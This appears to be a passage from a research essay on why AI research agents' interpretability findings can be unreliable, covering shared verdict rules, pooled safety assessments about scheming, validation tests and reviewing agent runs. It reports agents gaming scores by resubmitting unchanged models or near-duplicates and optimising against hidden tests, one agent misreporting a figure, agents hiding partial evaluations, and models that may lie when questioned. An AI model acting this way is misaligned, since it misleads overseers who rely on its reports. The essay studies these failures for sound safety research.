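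The English documentation for Hermes has version 1.0.1 of the Orchestra Research file, with the training code rewritten for version 6 and a note about the removed options. But the Chinese translation on the same website, Orchestra Research's *稀疏自编码器训练*, is still labelled 1.0.0. The old code is also in Skillshub's copy and in the one that the registry SkillsCat lists under Orchestra Research's own name. Registries can lag behind their sources, so Orchestra Research may have corrected its own file since those copies were made. Either way, only some users have received the correction.

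Installing a file can remove its last link to the source. To install Skillshub's copy of the Orchestra Research file, a user runs a command that downloads the collection, copies the file into a local folder and deletes the download. A later correction to the original reaches that folder only if Skillshub updates its copy and the user then installs the file again.

The outdated code is fairly harmless because it produces an error message, and an agent that sees the message can look up the new options. A badly chosen target produces no error. The corrected version keeps the four quality targets and the old "typical" sparsity penalty range of 0.00005 to 0.0001. A researcher who finds these numbers in three libraries might think that three groups of experts agree, but all three copies come from one author.

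The skill file's sparsity penalty is worth checking. It is 0.00008, while the training example in the SAELens guide uses 5, which is 62,500 times as large. The skill file may still be right, because the two examples train SAEs on different models, and a suitable penalty depends on the scale of the activations and of the other terms in the training objective. But the corrected skill file uses the guide's setting for rescaling activations and keeps the old penalty, and the two settings may not work together.

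A short training run would show whether the penalty is far too weak. If it is, too many features will be active at once, and the agent will see an L0 well above the target of 50 to 200. Raising the penalty to 0.0001, as the file advises when features are hard to interpret, would barely help. Any correction would then have to be made in every copy, including the one that already has the new code.

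### Safety assessments that pool the findings

The stakes are highest when someone combines many findings to decide whether a model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. Their argument has five main premises:

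1. The assessment has to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A reassuring estimate is useful only if it is also accurate.
2. Producing that estimate requires judgements that people systematically get wrong. Nobody can safely release a model just to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and probes, and then judge how much these reveal.
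3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to notice than people's. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect, and copies of one model share weights and training data.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. In this case, the error might come to light only after the release of a dangerous model.

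The fourth premise is the least certain. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible examples, such as an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model it is testing. They also cite evidence that current models cheat on impossible coding tasks, but acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch. They don't measure whether agents' research errors overlap more than people's do. Human researchers' errors aren't fully independent either, because they share training, methods and fashions.

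The fifth premise is strong for scheming but weaker for ordinary faults. Researchers can safely find a bad cutoff in a steering tool by trying the tool on directions with known effects, but they can't safely test whether a much more capable model would betray them if it had the chance.

A pooled assessment can be overconfident even if each finding is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being falsely reassuring about a scheming model. If the papers were independent, all ten would be falsely reassuring in about one in ten million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and this would make all ten papers reassuring whatever the truth, they would all be falsely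 reassuring in about one in 20 cases. Adding more papers based on the same theory can't lower that rate further.

A verdict rule can have the same effect as the shared theory. The ten papers might study different behaviours in different layers but use one steering tool to decide what counts as causal. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that a flaw in a metric that agents invent for themselves would pass into all later research that optimises for it.

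Readers who know that AI-generated research contains hidden errors can give it less weight, so a million AI-written papers might change their minds no more than a few thousand careful human ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and people would stay close to what they believed before. This is a good reply to any version of the argument in which volume alone overwhelms a careful reader.

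But the discount has to apply to the findings as a group. Suppose a sceptical reader lets each reassuring paper multiply the odds by only 1.5 instead of 8. Ten papers then multiply the odds by 58, and 100 papers by about 4 × 10¹⁷. If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every paper reassuring, the collection should never multiply the odds by more than 20. People may well apply such a limit to a source they distrust, but they can't apply it to a shared rule they don't know about. Three companies might publish separate findings without mentioning that their agents all used the same tool. The agents that read those findings may also be less sceptical than people, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest.

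Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the Bayesian belief network from safety engineering. This is a diagram of which findings depend on which assumptions, with a probability for each link. The calculation with five "causal" verdicts is a very small example, in which all five verdicts depend on whether the rule is sound. The method can work only if whoever draws the diagram knows that the runs shared a rule. Comparing papers two at a time may also miss a connection, because three findings can depend on each other as a group even when every pair looks independent. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the diagram, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement.

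### The advantages of a shared rule

Shared errors do less harm when researchers compare results. If two runs measure different directions with the same tool, subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared part of the error. If each result's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, that is half what it would be with independent errors. Suppose a tool overstates every effect by 6 points and reports 18 points for one direction and 12 for another. The true effects are 12 and 6, so the ranking and the gap are both correct. But with a cutoff of 10, the tool labels both directions "causal" when only the first should pass.

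A shared rule also prevents each agent from choosing a standard that suits its results, which is a real danger given the change in Claude Code's verdicts in the immigration experiment. If 20 agents use 20 private rules, someone has to find and correct the faults in each. With one shared rule, a single correction can fix all future runs. Researchers can also recalculate past verdicts if they kept the raw numbers and recorded which version of the rule produced each label.

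It is hard to notice that a shared rule needs correcting, because the agents using it can all make the same mistake for a long time. Agents with different rules sometimes disagree, which gives people a reason to investigate. A research group could use the shared rule everywhere and also apply a second, separately written rule to a sample of the results. In the earlier example, two "causal" verdicts from separate rules multiply the odds by about 19, compared with about 6 for two from the same rule.

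If a wrong rule runs on a central server, the toolmaker can correct it for everyone at once, although a bad update would spread just as quickly. When people copy the rule in a skill file, many agents still follow the same rule, but nobody can correct all the copies in one place.

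## Testing a finding by experiment

If 20 agents all report that the "this is a test" direction is causal, their agreement could come from the model they studied, the verdict rule in their shared tool, or what they already believed about such directions. A researcher can separate these explanations by changing one factor, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the conclusion changes. The table lists six such tests, starting roughly with those that need the fewest resources.

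| Test | Error it can reveal | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the label from the raw numbers | A label that doesn't follow from the tool's own rule | A bad rule, or a bad measurement |
| Vary the cutoff | A conclusion that holds only at the toolmaker's cutoff | A fault that shifts every measurement |
| Run known-answer tests with planted and absent effects | False "causal" labels and missed effects | Errors that occur only in cases unlike the test cases |
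| Scramble the tool's outputs | A conclusion the agent would reach without evidence | A bad rule that the agent applies faithfully |
| Remove or reverse the rule and rerun | A conclusion that follows the toolmaker's words | A bad measurement, or a bad rule the agent already believes |
| Use an independent method | A fault in the first tool's measurement or rule | A fault that both methods share |

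### Recomputing the label and moving the cutoff

The two easiest tests need only the raw numbers and a few lines of code. The first is to reapply the tool's cutoff to the raw numbers. If steering raised refusals by 12 points more than the control did and the cutoff is 15, a report of "causal" is mistaken. The second is to apply every plausible cutoff. The result can then be reported as "causal at any cutoff up to 12 points", which lets readers apply their own standard.

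The choice of cutoff can matter a lot in real data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined 40 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that an earlier study had labelled "value fetchers". Given a list of boxes and their contents, followed by "Box F contains the", a value fetcher should attend most to the object in Box F. Across 500 examples, the share in which a head attended most to the right object ranged from 2% to 90%. Of the 40 heads, 23 would pass a cutoff of 30%, 12 would pass 50%, and only 8 would pass 70%. Attention is just one sign of what a head does, so heads that fail a cutoff may still deserve the label. But the label alone doesn't show how much the heads differ.

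### Published findings as an answer key

The value fetchers were part of a larger test of whether agents can explain circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Haklay and colleagues chose six published circuit analyses, with circuits ranging from 8 to 64 attention heads. The best known, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups by function.

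The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to work out each one's role. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and it could write new prompts to test its hypotheses. A second step grouped components with similar descriptions. GPT-5 then matched the descriptions to the human ones. The agent analysed every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. For comparison, in a one-shot system, the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote a description straight away.

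Neither system consistently matched the experts, though both came fairly close, and the agent did no better than the one-shot system. However, the score was coarse and may have missed benefits of letting the agent choose its own experiments. GPT-5 only had to pick the closest of two to seven human descriptions, so random choices would be right 14% to 50% of the time. In one run on a head that copies the recipient's name, the agent also tried sentences about companies and concluded that the head works only for human names. The one-shot system could not run such a test, and running it did not raise the agent's score.

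Parts of the answer key were also doubtful. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head seems to favour the previous token, but whether 42% is enough for the name depends on the cutoff. It may also do so more consistently on the IOI sentences for which it got the label. An agent that accurately described the inconsistency could still lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

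Another problem is that an agent may remember the published answer, so a good score on a famous circuit is weak evidence that it could explain a new one. When asked what it knew about the IOI circuit, with no tools or web access, Claude correctly placed all 16 heads in five of the circuit's six groups and added only two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with more mistakes. Claude's ordinary work didn't reveal that it knew the circuit. It never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect even though it knew the published ones. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the circuit but guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

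### A cutoff of zero in the agent's prompt

The prompts in this experiment also contained a verdict rule. The documentation for activation patching told the agent how to interpret the effect of a patch from another prompt on the probability of the correct word:

- If the probability falls, the component was "contributing positively" and is necessary for the best performance.
- If it rises, the component was interfering, and removing it would improve performance.
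- If it stays exactly the same, the component either has no influence or encodes the same information in both prompts.

The agent's cutoff was zero, so a fall from 80% to 79.9% would have made a component "necessary". In their own analysis of patching results for the value fetchers, Haklay and colleagues counted an increase only if it was at least 1%. The documentation advised testing several prompts, which helps when small effects change sign from one prompt to the next, but not when a negligible effect always has the same sign.

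A second instruction required the agent to give a single hypothesis that explains the component's role on most prompts, and to address significant exceptions. Requiring a single hypothesis is reasonable for a component with one clear function, but awkward for a head that attends to the previous token 42% of the time.

In the published example of a final report, the agent wrote that a head "contributes positively to correct predictions", which is almost the documentation's wording. The agent may have copied the phrase, or it may have described a fall of 8 to 16 points in ordinary words. Both the agent and the one-shot system received the guidance, and the paper has no comparison without it, so the experiment can't show how much the rule affected the conclusions. As with SIEVE, anyone who downloads the code gets the rule embedded in it.

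### Planted and absent effects

Researchers can avoid a doubtful answer key by building the answers into the models they study. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each decision depended on one to four of ten facts, such as a car's colour or horsepower. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a confident false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

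An agent then saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool. When the models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient methods, which estimate how sensitive the decision is to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

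The false explanations make this a much better test. If a model explains itself truthfully, an agent with a useless tool can still get the right answer, and the tester may credit the tool. Someone testing steering verdicts could similarly include models that talk about being in a test even though this has no effect on their refusals.

Absent effects are just as important, because they reveal how often a rule returns "causal" when it shouldn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on null models, such as copies of the network with random weights or data with shuffled labels. The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. If *T* is the statistic for the real model and *B* the number of null models, the *p*-value is:

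*p* = (1 + number of null models with a statistic of at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

With 99 null models, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.01. Testing 20 layers with the corrected cutoff of 0.0025 requires at least 399 null models. The choice of null model also matters. A lenient rule might easily distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, because the two are so different, and still approve useless directions in the trained network. Random directions in the trained network are a harder and more relevant test.

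A single dataset can contain both kinds of effect. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which tests whether language models can understand simple statistical models, generates data from *y = 3x₀ + 2x₁* plus noise and adds a third variable that has no effect on *y*. It keeps 157 of its 200 tests out of development so that nobody can tune a system to them.

A known-answer test also needs enough cases. If a steering tool gave no false "causal" labels when tested on 60 directions known to do nothing, its false-positive rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, if causal directions were as rare as in the earlier example, more than half of its "causal" labels would be wrong.

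### Scrambling the evidence

If an agent reaches the same conclusion from meaningless data, the conclusion doesn't rest on the model under study. Haklay and colleagues tried this on the IOI circuit, the one Claude had memorised. They shuffled each tool result, for example by reassigning the logit lens's probabilities to random words, and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

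Haklay and colleagues ran both systems three times at each of seven noise levels, from α = 0 to α = 1. Scores fell substantially only when α was above 0.7. They conclude that memory can't fully explain the results, which seems right, since an agent that only recited the published circuit would have done equally well with pure noise.

The stable scores at lower noise are harder to interpret, because they could be due to memory or to the information that the mixture preserves. Suppose the logit lens originally gave "Mary" a probability of 90%. With α = 0.7, "Mary" would still have about 27%, while a random word would have 63%. The random word would change from prompt to prompt, but the correct name would keep appearing near the top of the list, and a capable model could easily detect this pattern. A stricter test would show the agent genuine results from the wrong component. These would look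 normal, so the agent would have no noise to filter out.

Scrambling can also test whether an agent relies on the numbers or the verdict. A researcher could replace the steering results with those of a random direction but keep the label "causal". An agent that still reported a causal direction would be relying on the label.

The most extreme version removes the evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four explanations that researchers had reached with natural language autoencoders, including the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. Both models' training data predate the explanations. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions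 knew the answers, so their wording may have helped the models. Even so, an agent that reports one of these causes after using a tool may not have needed the tool.

*PatternMiner* (2026) tested the effect of removing only the evidence from inside the model. Two agents studied a small network and wrote a mathematical rule for choosing valid moves. They had the same tools and saw the same outputs, but only one saw how the network's predictions changed when individual attention heads were swapped between examples. The agents chose different sets of heads, yet their rules succeeded on the same 168 of 249 test pairs. Each agent ran only one session, so the result only tentatively suggests that the internal evidence changed the account of the network more than the final rule's success.

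### Changing the rule and running again

Scrambling the data can't expose a bad rule, because an agent that faithfully applies the rule will still respond to the data. To expose a bad rule, the researcher has to change the rule and keep the data the same. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) is the closest published case, though it is from outside interpretability. It asked several language models which requirements in legal and technical documents an automated checker could decide, and rewrote the instructions for making that judgement.

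Rewording the criterion changed between 6.6% and 16.3% of each model's labels but hardly affected how often the models disagreed. A longer version added a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. With this version, disagreement fell by 31 percentage points on the EU's AI Act and by 20 points on the rules of FINRA, an American financial regulator, but did not fall on operational rules for agents.

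The models weren't always right when the extra guidance led them to agree. Their accuracy on these newly settled cases varied by 18 points depending on which examples the instructions contained, and it was 13 to 31 points lower than on cases where they had agreed without the guidance. A detailed rule in an interpretability tool could likewise make agents agree without making them right, and someone who measured only agreement would count this as an improvement.

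### Swapping parts of the model

An independent method should use neither the first tool's measurement nor its rule. Haklay and colleagues propose one for attention heads, which is to swap two of them. If the two heads do the same job, the swap should barely affect the model's output.

An attention head has two parts. The key and query matrices (KQ) determine which tokens it looks at, and the value and output matrices (OV) determine what it copies from them. The test swaps each part separately between two heads and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

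distance = ½(√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

Haklay and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples. They then scored each proposed grouping by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For a head with average distance *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, the silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives the average scores. Its last column gives Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the test's ranking of the systems' attempts agrees with the ranking based on the experts' groupings. A τ of 1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0 means they are unrelated.

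| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The test clearly separates the experts' groups from random ones. In the first circuit, a τ of 0.74 means that the test and the experts' key put about 87% of pairs of groupings in the same order, ignoring ties. For Pythia the figure is about 52%, no better than chance. The correlations for the other three circuits are moderate and statistically significant, but the *p*-values may be too small because each set of five groupings came from a single analysis, so the groupings weren't independent.

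The experts may be wrong in some of the disagreements. On acronyms, each system's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16, although picking the best of 15 attempts favours the systems. However, the swap test can't show what a group does. An agent that correctly grouped four heads would get the same score even if its description of them were entirely wrong. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

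### Predicting what a change will do

Another independent check is whether an explanation predicts behaviour in new cases. If the model refuses because it recognises a test, removing the signs of a test should reduce refusals. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such cases on a large scale.

CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, and an investigating agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the range is 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", wrong answers fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

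Before the agent tries any edits, the system sets a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and a separate model applies it to every answer. The agent therefore can't redefine the behaviour halfway through. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the agent's edits as the truth, not its written explanation.

Under CHIVE's verdict rule, a claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by at most 15. CHIVE deliberately discards everything in between. With 30 answers before and after the edit, chance alone could move a rate near 50% by up to about 25 points, so a single cutoff at 30 would produce many wrong labels. The test therefore omits moderate effects, which may be common in practice.

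Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help an agent predict these results. The agent read one conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. One such tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

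| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result also held for a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts.

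The agents used the tools, and the natural language autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 10% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "no effect". This lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% when it didn't. The tool's descriptions stated that one thing caused another for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. The tool returned no verdict, and in some cases the agent seems to have wrongly taken the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none.

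All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. These often leave traces unrelated to the prompt, like "Culinary" in the cake model, but the causes in CHIVE were ordinary features of the prompt. A tool can therefore do well on planted effects and still fail on natural ones, which is a serious limitation of known-answer tests.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching from CHIVE because an agent that can intervene could approximate the experiment it is supposed to predict, so the results are not evidence against a steering tool's "causal" label. CHIVE also can't check tools where they are most useful, which is when the prompt can't be edited cleanly, since otherwise someone could simply run the edit. Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims based on tools that read activations as only suggestive evidence.

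### Tests that the agent never sees

Held-out tests work well when the goal is to change behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods.

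The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would score their methods but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved 60%, 60% and 0% would score zero rather than the ordinary average of 40%. Each problem had another benchmark in files that the agents had no permission to read. Agents also had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a monitor checked the description against the code.

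The best methods achieved between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for gaming a reward) of the possible improvement. For all ten problems, the top method also scored higher than the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they added a final test, Petri, in which another model invents new scenarios. The methods improved on the original models in almost every Petri comparison.

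The hidden tests also protected against luck, because a lucky score on the known benchmarks is unlikely to recur on a hidden one. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score.

Even this system had a verdict rule that is easy to misread. A method failed the check for side effects only if the model's score on some general skill fell so far below the original model's that their confidence intervals didn't overlap. With 200 to 300 questions per skill, the rule allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a pass rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the skill is unchanged.

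Hidden tests are much harder to build for claims about mechanisms. People can broadly agree on whether a model gave in to a jailbreak, but they may describe the same attention head at different levels of detail and all be right. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compares the SAE features that agents choose with an expert's choices. In 13 tasks, every agent chose a different feature from the expert at least once. A different feature can still work. When GLM-5.2's choice for a clinical concept was used to steer a model asked to introduce itself, the model described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. The feature clearly had a medical effect, although the model no longer followed the request properly. Agreement with the expert and success at steering are different standards, and neither establishes that a feature is *the* mechanism.

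Planted rules don't fully solve this. Zhong and colleagues know exactly which facts determine their models' decisions, but they don't claim that the models store the rules as explicit decision trees. Their answer key covers what a model responds to, but not how it calculates its decisions. A hidden set of interventions would come closer to testing a mechanism. An agent could predict what will happen when someone removes a head or steers along a direction on new prompts. Two different explanations might still lead to the same predictions, but a wrong prediction would count against the explanation behind it.

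### An experiment with three versions of the rule

None of these studies isolates the effect of a verdict rule in an interpretability tool, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would choose one model and store the results of steering it along 12 directions, with several strengths, prompts and random controls. Four directions would have large effects, four would have none, and four would have effects close to 10 points. Agents could analyse the stored results as they liked but couldn't collect new ones.

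Every agent would get the same model, data, question and tool, and the runs would differ only in one passage of the tool's text:

- In 20 runs, the text says that an effect of at least 10 points is causal.
- In 20 runs, a neutral passage of similar length replaces the rule.
- In 20 runs, the text reverses the rule, so that an effect below 10 points is causal.

For each direction, the agent would report its estimate of the effect and its conclusion. The researchers would score these separately, because the immigration study had shown that verdicts can move from 10% to 90% support with almost no change in the estimates. The people scoring the conclusions shouldn't know which text the agent received. The main patterns would have different explanations:

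| Estimates | Conclusions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all three groups | Same in all three groups | The agents use their own standard |
| Same in all three groups | Follow the rule, even when reversed | The agents defer to the tool's text |
| Same in all three groups | Change with the ordinary rule but not the reversed one | The agents accept a plausible rule and reject an absurd one |
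| Differ between groups | Differ between groups | The rule also affects how the agents analyse the data |

The directions with effects close to 10 points would be the most informative. An agent without a rule would probably call a 40-point effect causal anyway, so the ordinary rule could hardly change that conclusion. The reversed rule helps detect blind obedience, but an agent that rejects it might still accept a subtler mistake. A fourth group with a cutoff of 20 points would test this more realistic case.

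If agents called a given direction causal in about half the runs, an experiment with 20 runs per group would reliably detect only differences of at least about 45 percentage points between two groups. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 100 runs per group. The 12 conclusions within a run share an agent and its choices, so counting them as 12 independent results would overstate the precision of the results.

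Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. A CHIVE investigation costs about $2 in model fees, so 60 runs at ten times that price would cost $1,200. If the researchers used directions with planted effects, they could also measure whether the ordinary rule made the agents' conclusions more accurate. This matters because a rule that changed many conclusions might be working as its author intended, if most of the changes were corrections.

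## How people review an agent's research run

Few readers of an agent's finding will rerun the experiment. They have perhaps an hour to read the report, and they may never open the folder of code and logs. They can't tell from the sentence "this direction is causal" whether the agent compared the effect with several controls or copied the word "causal" from a tool's output.

A closer reading of the report often doesn't help, because a clear and consistent report can still misdescribe the work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent studying the energy use of small neural networks reported that pruning half of one network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file has 1,191.4 for the pruned network, the same as before pruning, so the agent had apparently halved the number while writing the report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a research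 agent evaluated its method on only part of the dataset in one run and on synthetic data in another. Neither resulting paper mentioned this.

Reviewers can find such problems in the files behind a report, but this takes time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that a research agent is auditable only if outside reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the research took, and without rerunning experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs. Few agents would meet this standard today. Independent evaluators of one early system, the AI Scientist, spent hours going through its code and logs to work out what it had actually optimised for.

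### First impressions of three runs

Even the researchers who set up a run can misjudge it. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* (2026), Arcadia Impact describes three tasks that its alignment team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scored every submission, and the agents could see the scores on a leaderboard.

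The team's best method for studying a run was the "check-in". They copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was, and whether it would behave differently without the competition. A judge model then scored the agent from 0 (it cared only about the measurement) to 100 (it pursued what the researchers really wanted).

**Synthetic concepts.** The first task was to teach a model invented groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. The researcher knew the task well and first reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, which the steadily rising scores seemed to confirm. The check-ins led the team to three agents whose behaviour the researcher had missed. One had stopped its own run to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the hidden test, and the third had submitted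 more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. This didn't spoil the run as a whole.

In the second task, the agents had to train a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) into a model so that the behaviour would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, but it was still hard to verify because the agents' language became steadily less comprehensible. The title of one late submission included "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". A second run with one fewer agent went similarly, which suggests that the agents' behaviour wasn't a fluke.

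The third task was to write a blog post, judged by language models, with evidence for the claim that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that identical text could score 5.75 or 3.0 and kept resubmitting it. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring, and gave them a human-written draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. When the team repeated the task with a different model, the researcher at first dismissed the new run entirely. This time the first impression was too harsh, as the check-ins showed stretches of real work, including by an agent that had restarted with a fresh context and begun to collect data from an online forum. Arcadia Impact admits that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the bad behaviour.

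The researchers' first impressions were too favourable in one case and too negative in another. Arcadia Impact suspects that people who already have an opinion of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

The team found that asking the model about its work was "surprisingly effective", but warned that the model can lie. The question about competition is also leading. There were only three tasks and no count of false alarms or missed problems, so it is unclear how far to trust a low score. The answers seem most useful for showing reviewers where to look. If an agent admits to resubmitting near-duplicates, for example, a reviewer can check the submissions.

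A check-in of this kind would probably miss a rule built into the agent's tool, because an agent that trusts the tool could honestly answer that its goal is to find causal directions. A reviewer could ask what the agent would have concluded from the raw numbers alone, but the agent could only guess. Rerunning it without the rule would be a much better test.

### Recovering the agent's decisions

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers about how they review long runs. The interviewees' agents ran for anywhere from a few minutes to more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another lost a whole experiment to a single wrong if-statement, and noticed only because an expert could tell the result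 was suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found an error in the code that had affected the result.

They also struggled to combine the outputs of a run, for example when checking which findings contradicted each other. One neuroscientist built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, stages of the experiment as columns, and a verdict on the hypothesis in each cell. Such a table makes patterns easy to see, but they could be misleading if a bad rule produced the verdicts.

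Suh and colleagues built Atlas in response. It displays a run as a tree with the research goal at the root and a node for each of the agent's turns. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded. Researchers can arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they depend on each other. They can also click from an output to the decision that led to it.

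In a trial, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on their own questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs had produced about 170 items on average, and the researchers had 20 minutes to review each run. Both interfaces included the full transcript. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and the median for making sense of the outputs was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 without it. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it on a 20-point scale. Three participants found it easier to keep track of where they were in the ordinary interface.

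These are clear differences in how the participants felt, but Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether people caught more errors. Encouragingly, one of six participants who used Atlas for about a week caught an error this way. They had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, and then learned from the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

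A tree of decisions also omits the rules built into tools. It shows what the agent chose and rejected, but the agent never chose the tool's cutoff, so the cutoff has no branch. The reviewer would probably see only a node where the agent called the tool and got "causal" back.

### Tracing one sentence back to the data

Suppose an agent has run a steering tool on 40 directions and reports that "direction 12 is causal". A reviewer can check this claim by tracing it from the report back to the prompts behind it, which is much easier if the agent's files are well organised. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) has one folder only for raw results, another for the agents' reports and checks, and a third for the trace of conversations and tool calls. The example below uses a similar layout, with invented file names and findings.

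| Step | Question to ask | Where to look | What the reviewer finds |
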